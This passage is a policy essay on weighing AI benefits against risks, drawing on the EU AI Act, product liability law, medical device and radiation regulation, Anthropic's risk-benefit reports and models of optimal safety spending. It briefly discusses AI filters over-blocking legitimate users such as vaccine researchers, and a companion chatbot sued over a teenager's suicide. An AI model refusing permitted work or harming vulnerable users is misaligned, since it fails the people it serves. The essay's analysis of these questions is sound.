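The most basic complaint is that the Act doesn't weigh benefits. People take risks to gain something, so on this view nobody can decide which risks are acceptable by looking only at harms, and failing to use a helpful system can also do harm. Ebers gives the example of a very accurate medical device whose workings nobody can explain. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that the benefits outweigh such a risk. Ebers finds it unclear whether the same argument works under the AI Act, although both laws apply to the device. The Omnibus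 partly addresses this overlap, because the Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. But it may do so only if the overall level of protection doesn't fall, so it can't use this power to accept less protection in return for a benefit.

Ebers also objects that Annex III sorts systems by broad category instead of assessing the risk of each case. A tool that finds duplicate files can be on the list because of the sector it is used in, and its provider then has to show that it qualifies for the exemption. Meanwhile, health software that could hurt patients may escape the high-risk tier because it falls outside the definition of a medical device. The Commission's draft guidelines on general principles describe the high-risk category as limited and proportionate. But Ebers points out that neither the Act nor its supporting documents explain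 how lawmakers chose the areas on the list, and concludes that the choice was largely a political compromise. Ebers also considers the 10²⁵ threshold largely a political compromise, attributing it to French and German lobbying on behalf of the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

The complaint that the list misses dangerous systems seems the stronger of the two. The provider of a harmless tool on the list must complete an assessment and a registration, and the Omnibus has shortened the registration form. The high-risk protections don't apply to a dangerous use that isn't on the list, and *Article 7* lets the Commission add uses only within the eight existing areas. If companion chatbots for lonely adults turned out to be dangerous and fitted none of those areas, for example, the EU would need new legislation to add them.

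### Where benefit enters the Act

Benefit also has a limited role. Article 7(2) gives the Commission eleven factors to consider before it adds a use to the list of high-risk uses. Most concern hazard in a broad sense: how widely people use the system, how autonomously it acts, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm can be undone. Another factor is "the magnitude and likelihood of benefit" to individuals, groups or society.

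This is a weak form of the allowance reading of "track benefit". Benefit can help to keep a use off the list, but it doesn't excuse a listed system from its duties. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses any significant risk and the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Benefit is also an odd factor to include in Article 7(2), which is supposed to establish whether a new use is at least as risky as those already listed, because a large benefit doesn't make a harm less likely or less severe. Ebers would make benefit a separate criterion and weigh it against the risk, which would at least be clearer.

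Benefit matters more in one of the prohibitions. The Act generally forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, but makes exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Before using it, the authorities must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without it, and how it would affect the rights of everyone it scans. They therefore compare benefit and harm for a particular deployment, and the Act limits where, when and on whom the police may use the system.

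Ebers also makes a serious argument against extending such comparisons to the whole Act. Risk analysis usually adds up effects across society, so a large total gain can hide a grave wrong to a few people. Suppose a hiring tool saves 10,000 applicants a week of waiting but rejects 50 because of their ethnicity. The total might look favourable, but the 50 still have a right not to suffer discrimination. Drawing on the legal scholars Yeung and Bygrave, Ebers argues that violations of rights can't be placed on a scale from trivial to serious.

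Ebers takes this as a reason to doubt that a risk-based law is suited to protecting rights at all. The same point also limits the call for a risk-benefit analysis. Ebers's medical example works because the patient who bears the risk of an unexplained diagnosis also gains from its accuracy. In the hiring example, one group gains and another loses something that the law guarantees to each person. A regulator could accept the first trade without accepting the second. Article 7(2) does not distinguish between them, since it refers to benefits for "individuals, groups, or society at large" regardless of whether the same people bear the harm.

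### Scoring risk by scenario

Novelli and colleagues would keep the Act's tiers but assess risk in realistic scenarios, because a system's general field of use is not enough to judge its risk. Their scheme, drawn from climate science, considers the response to the danger as well as hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and allows for these factors making one another worse. They would then use a proportionality test to balance the values at stake.

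Suppose the triage tool ranks one in 1,000 seriously ill patients too low. A city hospital sees 20,000 such patients a year, so the tool makes 20 of these errors, and nurses who check every ranking catch 18. A rural hospital sees 5,000, so the tool makes five errors, but at night nobody has time to check and all five go unnoticed. Annex III treats the two hospitals alike, even though the rural one has a quarter of the exposure and more than twice the residual risk.

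A scenario score has practical drawbacks for assigning tiers. The provider has to know its duties before it sells the tool, when it may not know which hospitals will buy it or how busy their nurses will be. The error rates would often be guesses, and a provider that wanted a lower tier could choose favourable scenarios. A fixed list is cruder but more predictable. The method seems better suited to two other uses that Novelli and colleagues propose: judging whether a risk is significant, which the Article 6 exemption requires, and helping deployers manage their own risks. For example, the rural hospital could find that it needs another nurse at night without anyone having to reclassify the tool.

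Ebers would also adjust duties within the tier, and thinks the Act's wording already allows this. Human oversight, for instance, must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Ebers wants regulators to require less of software that follows fixed rules, because it is more predictable than machine learning systems. A provider would then owe more care when the possible harm is severe or when the system's behaviour is hard to predict.

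That principle weakens another of Ebers's objections, that the rules for general-purpose models aren't truly risk-based because nobody can put a probability on a systemic risk. If uncertainty is a reason for more care, the lack of a probability can't justify taking less. The levels for aviation software, which depend only on severity, rest on the same reasoning.

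## The case for weighing benefit

Ebers's complaint that the AI Act gives benefit too small a role rests on the idea that refusing a useful system also does harm. If a triage tool would save 20 patients a year, keeping it out of hospitals for a year results in 20 deaths. Those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients whom the tool would have saved, whereas if an approved system kills someone, the victim is known and the family can sue. People who want benefit weighed think this makes regulators too cautious unless the rules require them to count both kinds of harm.

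*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing self-driving cars onto American roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier start saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. This is good support for tolerating imperfect safety where failures are limited, since a crash kills a few people at most and a company can withdraw a bad fleet. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because one failure could outweigh decades of gains.

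Making an AI system less useful can also lead to deaths, for example when a filter meant to stop bioterrorists blocks people who work on vaccines. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), co-founder Daniela Amodei gives examples of what users would lose. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team turned clinic registers into dashboards that flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Security staff used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These examples come from the company that sells Claude, and they measure work done or time saved rather than improvements in people's health or safety, but they still deserve some weight.

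### Starr's cube law

The claim that people accept more risk for more gain has a well-known number attached to it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit:

accepted risk ≈ constant × benefit³

If the benefit doubles, the accepted risk rises eightfold.

Starr assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so existing statistics would show what people accept. He measured the risk of an activity in deaths per hour of exposure. For activities that people choose, such as skiing, he measured the benefit by what the average participant spent. For those they can't easily avoid, such as the use of electric power, he estimated how much the activity added to a person's income. He found direct evidence for the exponent in mining,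 where accident rates rose with roughly the third power of wages.

He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose as from those others impose on them. Since a thousand is ten cubed, his formula implies that an imposed risk needs about ten times the benefit to be as acceptable as a chosen risk of the same size.

Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen re-examined Starr's data in 1975 and concluded that the exponent depended too heavily on his assumptions and on how one handled the figures. Starr's starting point is also doubtful. A miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby, or without knowing how dangerous it is. In either case, taking the job is weak evidence of what risk the miner finds acceptable.

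In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also judged how much safer each one would have to become to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could become and still be acceptable.

Participants' ratings of benefit and current risk had little systematic relation. They rated handguns, smoking and motorcycles high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccinations low in risk and high in benefit. They thought most current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance. But when the researchers adjusted each risk rating to the level participants called acceptable, the adjusted ratings did rise with benefit. Participants also set a stricter standard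 for some kinds of risk, such as unfamiliar or involuntary ones.

The study's sample of 76 politically active Oregonians isn't representative. Still, the study supports a modest version of the allowance reading, in which people would allow a more useful activity to be somewhat riskier. It doesn't support the idea that any risk the public currently tolerates must be acceptable. This matters for AI because some people take a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users as proof that those users accept its risks.

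### Defective designs in US law

American courts have weighed risk against usefulness for decades when someone sues over a product's design. They first used a different test, set out in the American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement, a summary of US case law that often influences judges but doesn't bind them. Under that test, a manufacturer was liable for a product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, even if the manufacturer had taken all reasonable care. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that most cases then concerned manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The test worked well for those cases but badly for products that were built as designed but still hurt people.

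For design cases, courts turned to a risk-utility test, in which they compare a design's good features with its bad ones. Under the 1998 Restatement's version, an injured person must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Twerski and Henderson, who drafted that Restatement, say in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they wanted to capture Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence, which requires a person to take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss.

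Suppose a guard would add $10 to the price of a power saw and prevent one $200,000 injury for every 10,000 saws. The guard would save $20 of expected injury per saw, so a saw without it is probably defective. If the guard also stops the saw from cutting thick boards, which is worth $15 to the average buyer, its full cost is $25. That is more than it saves, so the manufacturer may leave it off. Usefulness therefore counts in the manufacturer's favour, but only the usefulness that the safer design would sacrifice, not the total value of saws to carpenters.

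Twerski and Henderson rejected what they call category liability. Under it, a court would weigh all the risks of a product such as whisky against all its benefits, and could hold every distiller liable if the risks were greater, even though nobody can make a safer whisky that is still whisky. They report that American courts have never done this.

The drafters, Twerski and Henderson, also report that in the overwhelming majority of states, design claims reach a jury only if the injured person offers plausible proof of a reasonable alternative. After reviewing ten years of cases on their own standard, they concluded that "we got it right the first time". Sharkey disagrees, describing the alternative-design test as especially demanding and not widely adopted. They may disagree partly because Twerski and Henderson classify courts by the evidence judges require rather than the words judges use.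 Either way, most American courts use some form of risk-utility test, which compares a product's risk with its usefulness.

### When low value counts against the maker

The 1998 Restatement leaves room for one exception, in comment e to section 2. It notes that several courts have suggested holding a manufacturer liable without proof of a safer alternative if a design has low social utility and is very dangerous. Its example is a novelty cigar that explodes and sets a man's beard on fire. Even if there is no safer way to produce the same prank, a jury could decide that the prank is worth so little that nobody should have sold the cigar.

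Comment e also discusses a toy gun that fires hard pellets. If children would be just as happy with a gun that shoots water or soft pellets, that gun is a reasonable alternative design and the ordinary test is enough. The exception matters if buyers want the hard pellets because they make the gun realistic. The quality they pay for then also injures people, so any safer gun would be a different toy.

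Lawmakers have kept this exception narrow. In 1983 New Jersey's highest court allowed a jury to consider whether an above-ground swimming pool was too dangerous to sell, even if no safer design existed. Four years later the state's legislature limited such claims to egregiously unsafe products that have "little or no usefulness" and whose dangers either threaten bystanders or aren't apparent to ordinary users. A swimming pool has obvious uses, so it would be hard to show that one meets these conditions.

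The talking toy bear probably wouldn't need the exception either. A court could find it defective under the ordinary test by comparing it with a bear that runs on a small model and offers a few songs and stories. The talking bear's low value matters in that comparison because the simpler design would sacrifice little usefulness.

### Chatbots as products

Product liability applies only to products, which courts have traditionally distinguished from services and information. In 2020 a federal appeals court held in *Rodgers v. Christie* that a risk-scoring tool New Jersey judges used in bail decisions wasn't a product under the state's law, partly because nobody distributed it commercially. Sharkey argues that courts should instead consider whether something exposes society to grave, widespread harm, which would bring AI under product liability because of its scale.

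A federal judge in Florida took a step in that direction in May 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. The judge refused to dismiss the main claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also allowed a claim against Google as an alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

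Other judges have drawn a similar distinction for social media. In a large group of federal cases about harm to teenagers, the court examined platforms' features one by one and declined to decide whether an entire platform was a product. That approach suits a risk-utility test, because working out what an app would lose by adding age checks is much easier than working out the social value of chatbots.

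The harder cases will resemble the pellet gun. Some people use companion chatbots because the character seems to love them and never want the conversation to end. If those same traits harm a vulnerable user, a safer design removes part of what other users value, and a court will have to decide how much that part is worth.

A model's developer may also be sued over products that other companies build with the model. Sharkey compares this with a Supreme Court case about a turbine that another manufacturer fitted with asbestos parts. The Court held that the turbine's maker could have a duty to warn about the parts, and Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to act if it learned that customers were retraining the generator to produce abuse material. Sharkey also values lawsuits as a source of information, because companies that expect to defend a design in court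 have a reason to keep testing it after release, which produces better evidence of both its risks and its benefits.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

A few activities, such as blasting, carry strict liability, which means that whoever does them must pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. The American Law Institute once considered an activity's social value when deciding whether it belonged in this group, but later stopped.

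Its Second Restatement, in a 1977 volume, lists six factors:

- a high degree of risk;
- the likelihood that any harm will be great;
- the inability to remove the risk with reasonable care;
- how uncommon the activity is;
- how unsuitable it is for the place;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The last factor could protect an important local industry from strict liability. The drafters' comments cite oil and gas wells, which courts in Texas and Oklahoma did not regard as abnormally dangerous in rural areas, while courts in Kansas and Indiana did.

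Under the Third Restatement, strict liability depends only on whether an activity is uncommon and whether it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The activity's value to the community isn't part of the test. This makes sense because strict liability allows blasting but makes the blaster pay for the neighbours' broken windows. If the tunnel is as valuable as its builder says, the builder should be able to afford to replace them. Under the older test, a developer defending the autonomous research agent could have pointed to the discoveries it might make. Under the newer one, those discoveries would be a reason to allow the agent, but not to make others pay for the harm it causes.

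### What people may expect in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and allows claims against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

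A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances. Those the directive lists include the product's foreseeable use, its ability to learn after sale, and the needs of its intended users, but not its benefit. An injured person doesn't have to propose a better design. The maker can't defend the talking bear simply by proving that children love it.

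Expectations of safety can even be higher for a valuable product. It would be strange to accept more failures in a medical device because patients' lives depend on it. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from batches with a potential defect. It held that patients were entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety because of what the devices do and how vulnerable their users are.

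Benefit still plays some role, though. The 1985 directive uses a similar test, and some national judges have weighed risk against benefit to decide what people could expect. An English judge did so in 2016 in a case about a broken hip implant. People expect serious side effects from chemotherapy because they know what it is for. A court that relies on expectations may still consider benefit, but from the position of the person who could be hurt.

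### Medical devices: less risk without less benefit

Medical regulators consider a device's benefit before it is sold and when deciding how much safety work is enough. Under EU law, a device's risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. The manufacturer must also reduce those risks as far as possible, which the Medical Device Regulation defines as "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". It must start with the design, then add protections such as alarms, and rely on warnings and training only for the risks that remain.

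Suppose that over a year the triage tool saves 20 patients by spotting urgent cases early and causes two deaths by ranking other patients too low. It saves ten lives for each one lost. Adding a check on unusual blood pressure readings would halve the deaths without slowing anything down, so the ratio would rise to 20 to one, and the manufacturer has to add it. A further safeguard that sends every uncertain case to a doctor would halve the deaths again, but the longer queue would mean the tool saved only eight patients. The ratio would fall to 16 to one, so the manufacturer should leave the safeguard out. Regulators don't compute such a ratio, because benefits and harms rarely come in the same unit, but they reason the same way.

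The first step is as important as the second. The manufacturer can't stop reducing risk merely because the benefits are already ten times the harms. A large benefit justifies only the risk that nobody can remove without losing more benefit than the added safety is worth.

The regulation also covers some products that resemble medical devices but have no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and facial fillers. Because these products have no health benefit to weigh against their risks, they must pose no risk at all, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection. A small risk of infection is therefore easier to justify for a lens that corrects poor sight than for one that only changes eye colour.

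Manufacturers have to support the claimed benefit with clinical evidence, and an independent body generally checks their work for all but the lowest-risk devices. These rules make benefit a much more demanding criterion than it sounds. A developer that wanted the same treatment for a chatbot would need to show that the chatbot measurably improved its users' health or welfare beyond what it would otherwise have been.

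### Radiation: whether to do it at all

In radiation protection, benefit has a separate step of its own. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, sets out three principles:

1. **Justification.** A decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm.
2. **Optimisation.** Once a practice is justified, those responsible keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
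3. **Dose limits.** No member of the public should receive more than a set dose from planned sources, usually one millisievert a year.

Under the EU's Euratom directive of 2013, governments must ensure that a new type of practice is justified before anyone adopts it. The British government had already made such a decision in 2010, when it found two new designs of nuclear reactor justified after considering their contribution to secure, low-carbon electricity. Governments may also have to review an existing practice when new evidence appears about its effects or about other techniques.

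Many countries have long allowed smoke alarms that contain a tiny amount of radioactive americium, because they give early warning of fires and expose people to very little radiation. Optical alarms now do much the same job without radioactive material, and France has been phasing the older type out. The case for the older alarms has weakened because they now add less benefit, even though their radiation hasn't changed.

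The directive requires governments to prohibit manufacturers from deliberately adding radioactive substances to toys and personal ornaments, with no weighing of benefit against harm in each case. Governments must also ban the import and export of these products. A manufacturer can't get an exemption by keeping the dose very low or adding better shielding. Lawmakers decided in advance that decoration and play never justify deliberate exposure, so the same amount of americium could be legal in a smoke alarm but illegal in a doll.

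The ban on radioactive material in toys and jewellery is the clearest example of low value counting against a product, but a similar ban for AI would be hard to write. An inspector can detect americium in a toy with a suitable instrument, and hardly any toy needs it. An AI rule would forbid putting a model with certain dangerous abilities into a novelty, but those abilities come from the same general skill that makes the model good at telling stories. The rule would also need a list of trivial uses, which people would argue about far more than toys and jewellery.

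Justification does not replace the other principles. A hospital with an excellent reason to use X-rays still has to keep doses down, and a power station must stay within the public dose limit even if it supplies a million homes. The main exception is that dose limits don't apply to patients, because they receive both the dose and the benefit of the treatment, and a fixed limit could stop a doctor from curing them.

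### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Company policy also considers benefit. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company still listed as current in December, requires every Risk Report to include a "risk-benefit determination", the company's judgment on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the report and any plans that follow from it.

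The rules are stricter if Anthropic admits that industry-wide AI risk is high and defends its own models partly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. It must then analyse the benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, including those for safety research and policy. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

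In its first report, in February 2026, Anthropic sorted the benefits into three groups: especially beneficial uses of AI, work that makes safer practices feasible, and informing the world about AI. It made its second determination in its August *Risk Report* (2026), concluding that its models still pass a "societal cost-benefit test", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company rated the main catastrophic risks as low, so the benefits had little to outweigh. It also acknowledged that the balance could change as its systems become more capable.

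In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, lists the benefits that Anthropic cited in August. They include its long delay before releasing its Mythos Preview model, limits on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, support for some safety laws, safeguards, alignment research and the information it publishes. The list also includes beneficial deployments, but most of the items are about how Anthropic behaves as a company.

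A medical regulator weighs a different kind of benefit, because a device maker has to show that a particular device helps particular patients. If Anthropic's main benefit is that it sets a good example while working at the frontier, that benefit is the same whether a customer puts its model into a hospital or a toy bear, so it can't help anyone decide which of the two deserves more latitude. Safeguards could also be counted twice. Good ones already lower the estimate of risk, so they should count as a benefit only to the extent that they lead other companies to improve theirs.

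Mowshowitz finds some merit in several of the claims but objects that Anthropic is judging its own case: "Obviously they cannot be objective about this." The objection is stronger for benefit than for risk. Engineers can test whether a model helps with a dangerous task, but there is no agreed test for whether the world is better off because Anthropic exists, and a company that sincerely believes in its mission will tend to think it is. In the older fields, outsiders have a say: a jury decides whether a saw is defective, an independent body checks most medical devices, and a government decides whether a use of radiation is justified.

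To address this, Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company, have reasons to be candid, and publish their own assessment of its reasoning. Anthropic describes this as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand such a review, had not asked for one when the August report came out.

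METR has reviewed parts of the reports anyway, and has criticised them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that one of the February report's findings of very low risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their assessment of the August report as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic shared much more private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

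All three reviews cover risk. A reviewer could also challenge the claims about benefit, since the policy invites disagreement with any of a report's key claims. But Anthropic requires its reviewers to have expertise only in testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies, not in measuring whether patients, users or the public are better off.

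## Does a larger benefit change how much care is due?

A developer has to decide how carefully to build a system and whether to release it. Economists who study accidents treat these as separate decisions. In their standard model, a larger benefit affects only the decision about release.

### From the Hand formula to a model of care

The model's forerunner was a 1947 court case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge, the *Anna C*, had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with its cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. His formula compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, and it also underlies the risk-utility test for products.

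Suppose an attendant costs $50 a day and lowers the daily probability of a $100,000 accident by one in 1,000. The attendant prevents $100 of expected loss a day, so the owner should hire one. The formula doesn't include the profit from carrying flour.

The legal economist Steven Shavell added the other decision. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished care, which is how cautiously people do something, from activity, which is how much of it they do. A driver's care includes watching the road, and a driver's activity is the number of miles driven. For a single AI deployment, the activity decision is simply whether to go ahead. If V is the value of the deployment, x the spending on safety and L(x) the expected harm that remains after that spending, then:

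net value = V − x − L(x)

Each extra dollar of safety spending usually prevents less harm than the one before. The developer should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm, or −L′(x) = 1. The benefit V doesn't appear in this condition. It matters only for deciding whether to deploy, which is worthwhile only if V exceeds x + L(x).

Suppose L(x) = 100e^(−x/10), with L and x in millions of dollars. Expected harm is $100 million without safeguards, and each $6.9 million spent on safety halves it. The best amount to spend is $23.0 million, which leaves expected harm of $10 million, so the deployment is worthwhile only if V exceeds $33.0 million.

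| System | Value | Best spending | Harm left | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 5 | 23.0 | 10 | −28.0 |
| Useful tool | 50 | 23.0 | 10 | 17.0 |
| Very useful tool | 500 | 23.0 | 10 | 467.0 |
| Very useful tool with ten times the hazard | 500 | 46.1 | 10 | 443.9 |

If the toy's maker spent only 5 on safety to save money, expected harm would be 60.7, and the net loss would grow from 28.0 to 60.7. The maker should instead withhold the toy or make a less hazardous one. A simpler toy that is worth 3 and would do expected harm of 1 without safeguards has a net value of 2.

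In the last row, a hazard ten times as large justifies only twice the spending. The exact ratio depends on the curve, but the appropriate safety effort need not rise in direct proportion to the hazard.

The model supports part of the allowance reading, under which a more valuable system may pose more risk. Remaining harm of 10 is acceptable from a tool worth 50 but not from a toy worth 5. The tool's developer still has to take every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.

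The contribution reading is a worse guide to care. Suppose a rule required developers to spend 5% of a system's value on safety. The developer of the tool worth 500 would spend 25, which is about right. The developer of the tool worth 50 would spend only 2.5, leaving an expected harm of 78, so a worthwhile product would do more harm than good.

Courts that apply a negligence rule mostly judge how carefully an activity is done and ignore how much of it is done. Suppose a maker values a toy at 25, spends 23 on due care, and owes nothing for the remaining harm of 10. The maker sells the toy at a profit, although society loses 8. Under strict liability, the maker would also pay for the remaining harm and so would drop the toy. Shavell shows that where courts can't control the level of activity, they should generally require more care than the model's best level, partly because the extra cost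 discourages activities of little value.

### When benefit changes the best level of care

The system's benefit, V, drops out of the calculation only if safeguards leave the system as useful as before. Many AI safeguards make it less useful, such as filters on questions about viruses that also block vaccine researchers.

Suppose each $1 million spent on safeguards also removes 0.2% of the value of a system worth $500 million. That loss is another $1 million, so each million spent costs $2 million in total. The condition becomes −L′(x) = 2, the best spending falls from $23.0 million to $16.1 million, and the remaining harm rises from $10 million to $20 million. For a system worth $50 million, the same safeguards remove only $100,000 of value per million spent, and the best spending is $22.1 million. The more valuable system should therefore have fewer safeguards of this kind, which leaves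 it with more risk.

The developer of the more beneficial system still gives up more for safety overall. With 16.1 of spending and 16.1 of lost usefulness, its total safety effort is 32.2, against 24.3 for the system worth 50. The developer also has a strong reason to look for a better filter, since one that prevented as much harm without blocking legitimate questions would be worth 19.2 to society. The larger benefit doesn't excuse poor server security, because users lose nothing when the company protects its model from thieves.

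Benefit and care can also rise together because more people use a system. If the number of users doubles, the tool's value might rise from 50 to 100 and the expected harm without safeguards from 100 to 200. With one set of safeguards covering everyone, the best spending rises from 23.0 to 30.0 because exposure to harm has grown. If the existing users simply valued the tool twice as much, the best spending would stay at 23.0.

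In Shavell's model, people must take care again each time they act, as nurses do when they check every ranking from a triage tool. If the number of patients doubles, the nurses do twice as much checking in total, but no more for each patient.

### "Reasonably practicable" precautions

British workplace law requires many employers to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes Lord Justice Asquith's test. The mine's owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may skip a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate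 to the risk.

This comparison leaves out the value of the coal, so an employer can't justify a weak roof by the richness of the seam. Lost benefit can still count as part of the sacrifice, for example if securing the roof would close the road and stop production for a month. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the regulator HSE also deducts the employer's own gains, such as lower costs for replacing equipment, from the cost of a precaution.

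An employer must take more care under a requirement of gross disproportion than under the economic model. Suppose, for illustration, that an employer must take any precaution that costs up to three times the harm it prevents. In the earlier example, spending rises from 23.0 to 34.0 and remaining harm falls from 10 to 3.3, so the extra 11.0 prevents only 6.7 of harm. That is wasteful on the model's assumptions, but it may be sensible if employers tend to underestimate risks, or if they keep the savings while their workers bear the danger.

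The case is a somewhat weak foundation for such a strict test. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the case was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 act that now governs health and safety at work.

### Unknown probabilities, poor companies and irreversible harm

The best amount to spend on care depends on L(x), which nobody knows well for advanced AI. Suppose expected harm without safeguards is either 100 or 1,000. A developer who assumes 100 spends 23.0. If the expected harm is actually 1,000, harm of 100 remains, and society is 67.0 worse off than if the developer had known. A developer who wrongly assumes 1,000 spends 46.1 and leaves society 14.0 worse off, so in this example society loses much less from too much care than from too little.

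Someone who can't put probabilities on the two cases can use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. In this example, that means spending 36.7, which leaves society 6.2 worse off than it would have been with full knowledge, whichever case is true. The uncertainty justifies spending much more than 23.0, but the amount still doesn't depend on the system's benefit.

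Liability also fails if a company can't pay for the harm it does. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a system with a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can expect to pay at most 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. If safeguards work as in the earlier example, the first million spent on them would save the developer only about $950,000, so it has no financial reason to spend anything.

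A negligence rule wouldn't help, because due care costs $23.0 million and the developer would rather risk losing the lawsuit. The developer would also release any product worth more than $10 million to it, even though release only becomes worthwhile for society at $33.0 million. A pandemic could do more damage than any AI company could pay for, so for harms on that scale someone other than the courts has to make sure developers take enough care.

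If harm is irreversible, the timing of a release also matters. Suppose a system would provide 60 units of value in its first year but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would do 800 units of permanent harm. A year of testing would reveal the flaw. Waiting gives up 60 units of value and avoids 80 units of expected harm, so the developer should wait. If the developer could notice the flaw in use and withdraw the system after 80 units of harm, the expected harm would be 8 units and releasing the system at once would be better.

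Delay is a safeguard, but people go without the benefit in the meantime. If the first year were worth 100, immediate release would be better even with the irreversible flaw. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a more general finding by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that irreversible harms can make it best to delay adopting a transformative technology.

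### Jones on spending against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to reduce the risk that it kills everyone. In a 2024 paper, he had considered whether to develop it. His answer depended heavily on the benefit, and relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer.

Jones starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than GDP per person.

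In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. The baseline assumptions are as follows:

- The risk of extinction is 1% without safety spending, and it arrives once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations have no weight.

The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or roughly $13,400 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 2%, the best spending is 23.2% of GDP, so doubling the hazard again less than doubles the effort. Giving weight to as many future people as are alive today raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

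Benefit affects care in this model because extinction would also destroy the good AI had done. If AI made the rest of a person's life worth $15 million instead of $10 million, optimal spending would rise from 15.8% to 20.2% of GDP. In the earlier notation, part of V has moved inside L(x). A larger benefit therefore calls for more care when an accident could wipe out that benefit. A faulty triage tool wouldn't wipe out the benefits of the rest of medicine, so this argument applies mainly to catastrophes.

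The weak point is the assumption about how well safety spending works. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the best spending falls to 7.2%. If the initial risk is 0.1%, it falls to zero. Jones also ran ten million simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations.

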